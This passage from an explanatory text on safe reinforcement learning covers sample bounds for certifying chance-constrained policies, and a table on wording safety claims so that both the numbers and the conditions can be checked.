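Here k is the largest possible number of next states for any state-action pair, and ζ is the chance that the certificate is invalid. With 400 state-action pairs, k = 2, ζ = 0.05 and n = 5,000, the probability is 0.35 percent. If the unseen state were a crash, an episode that takes the action 20 times would have a worst-case violation probability of about 7 percent. More samples lower this probability but never reduce it to zero.

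If no policy passes the test with a small additional margin, the method returns "UNRESOLVED" instead of a policy. This doesn't mean that the task is unsafe. There may be too few samples, or every policy may be too close to the limit. Lu and Yi prove that the method succeeds with probability at least 1 − ζ if some policy's violation probability, after rounding, is below the limit by at least ρ and the total number of samples is of the order of

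|S||A| × [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

for a fixed k and ignoring logarithms. They also prove a matching lower bound. Halving ρ quadruples the second term. An almost-sure constraint allows no violations, so no policy can be below its limit by a positive ρ.

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where at most 15 percent of episodes could exceed the overload budget. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy in all 60. A second method, which limited expected cost strictly enough to imply the same chance constraint, returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With far more data, the second method's reward came within about 0.2 percent of the best, so the first method's main advantage was that it needed less data.

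An offline project usually can't apply this theorem directly, because the theorem requires a simulator that can sample every state-action pair. It also assumes finitely many states, a known k and a solver for a planning problem that is hard in general.

### How to word a claim

The wordings below apply to a finished policy unless they name something else. Someone else should be able to check both the number and the conditions.

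| Wording | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe on average in simulation" | Average cost within the limit, with its uncertainty and the numbers of runs and episodes | How many episodes exceed the limit |
| "No violations in 300 simulated episodes" | The count and the test conditions | A true violation rate of up to about 1 percent |
| "At most 0.1 percent of episodes violate, with 95 percent confidence, under these starting states" | 2,995 independent episodes without a violation, or more episodes with a few, under conditions chosen beforehand | Other starting states and environments |
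| "At least 90 percent of training runs on this log produce a policy that meets the target, with 95 percent confidence" | 29 independent runs, all of which meet the target in large separate tests | Results with a different log |
| "At most 1 percent of episodes violate, with 95 percent confidence, if these assumptions hold" | A certificate from the log, and a reason to believe each assumption | Whether the assumptions are true |
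| "No episode violates if this list of transitions is complete" | A proof for the program as it runs, and evidence for the list from outside the log | A transition missing from the list |

A claim should also specify what it certifies. *Certified Safety Curation* uses 200 labelled episodes to certify that at most 25 percent of the selected training episodes exceed the budget, with an error probability of at most 10 percent. This guarantee covers the training data. The paper reports the policy's cost separately and does not bound it.

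The word "confidence" needs careful interpretation when a method can decline to issue a certificate. In *Certified Safety Curation*, the 10 percent limits how often the procedure issues a wrong certificate, as a share of all attempts, including those where it declines. Suppose it issues certificates in 120 of 1,000 attempts, and 80 of them are wrong. Wrong certificates then make up 8 percent of all attempts, which is within the limit, but two thirds of the certificates issued. A report should therefore include how often the method declined.

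More exact wording is often enough to fix a published claim. For example, Zheng and colleagues claimed that FISOR can guarantee safety in all tasks. They could have written that its average cost was within the limit on all 26 benchmark tasks, with 60 simulated episodes per task.

For the warehouse robot, a complete claim might read: "In 8,000 simulated episodes of 1,000 steps, with starting positions drawn from the March log and the old floor, 2 episodes exceeded the budget of 10. Under these conditions, at most 0.08 percent of this policy's episodes exceed the budget, with 95 percent confidence." If someone polishes the floor, the claim no longer applies, and the policy needs a new test.
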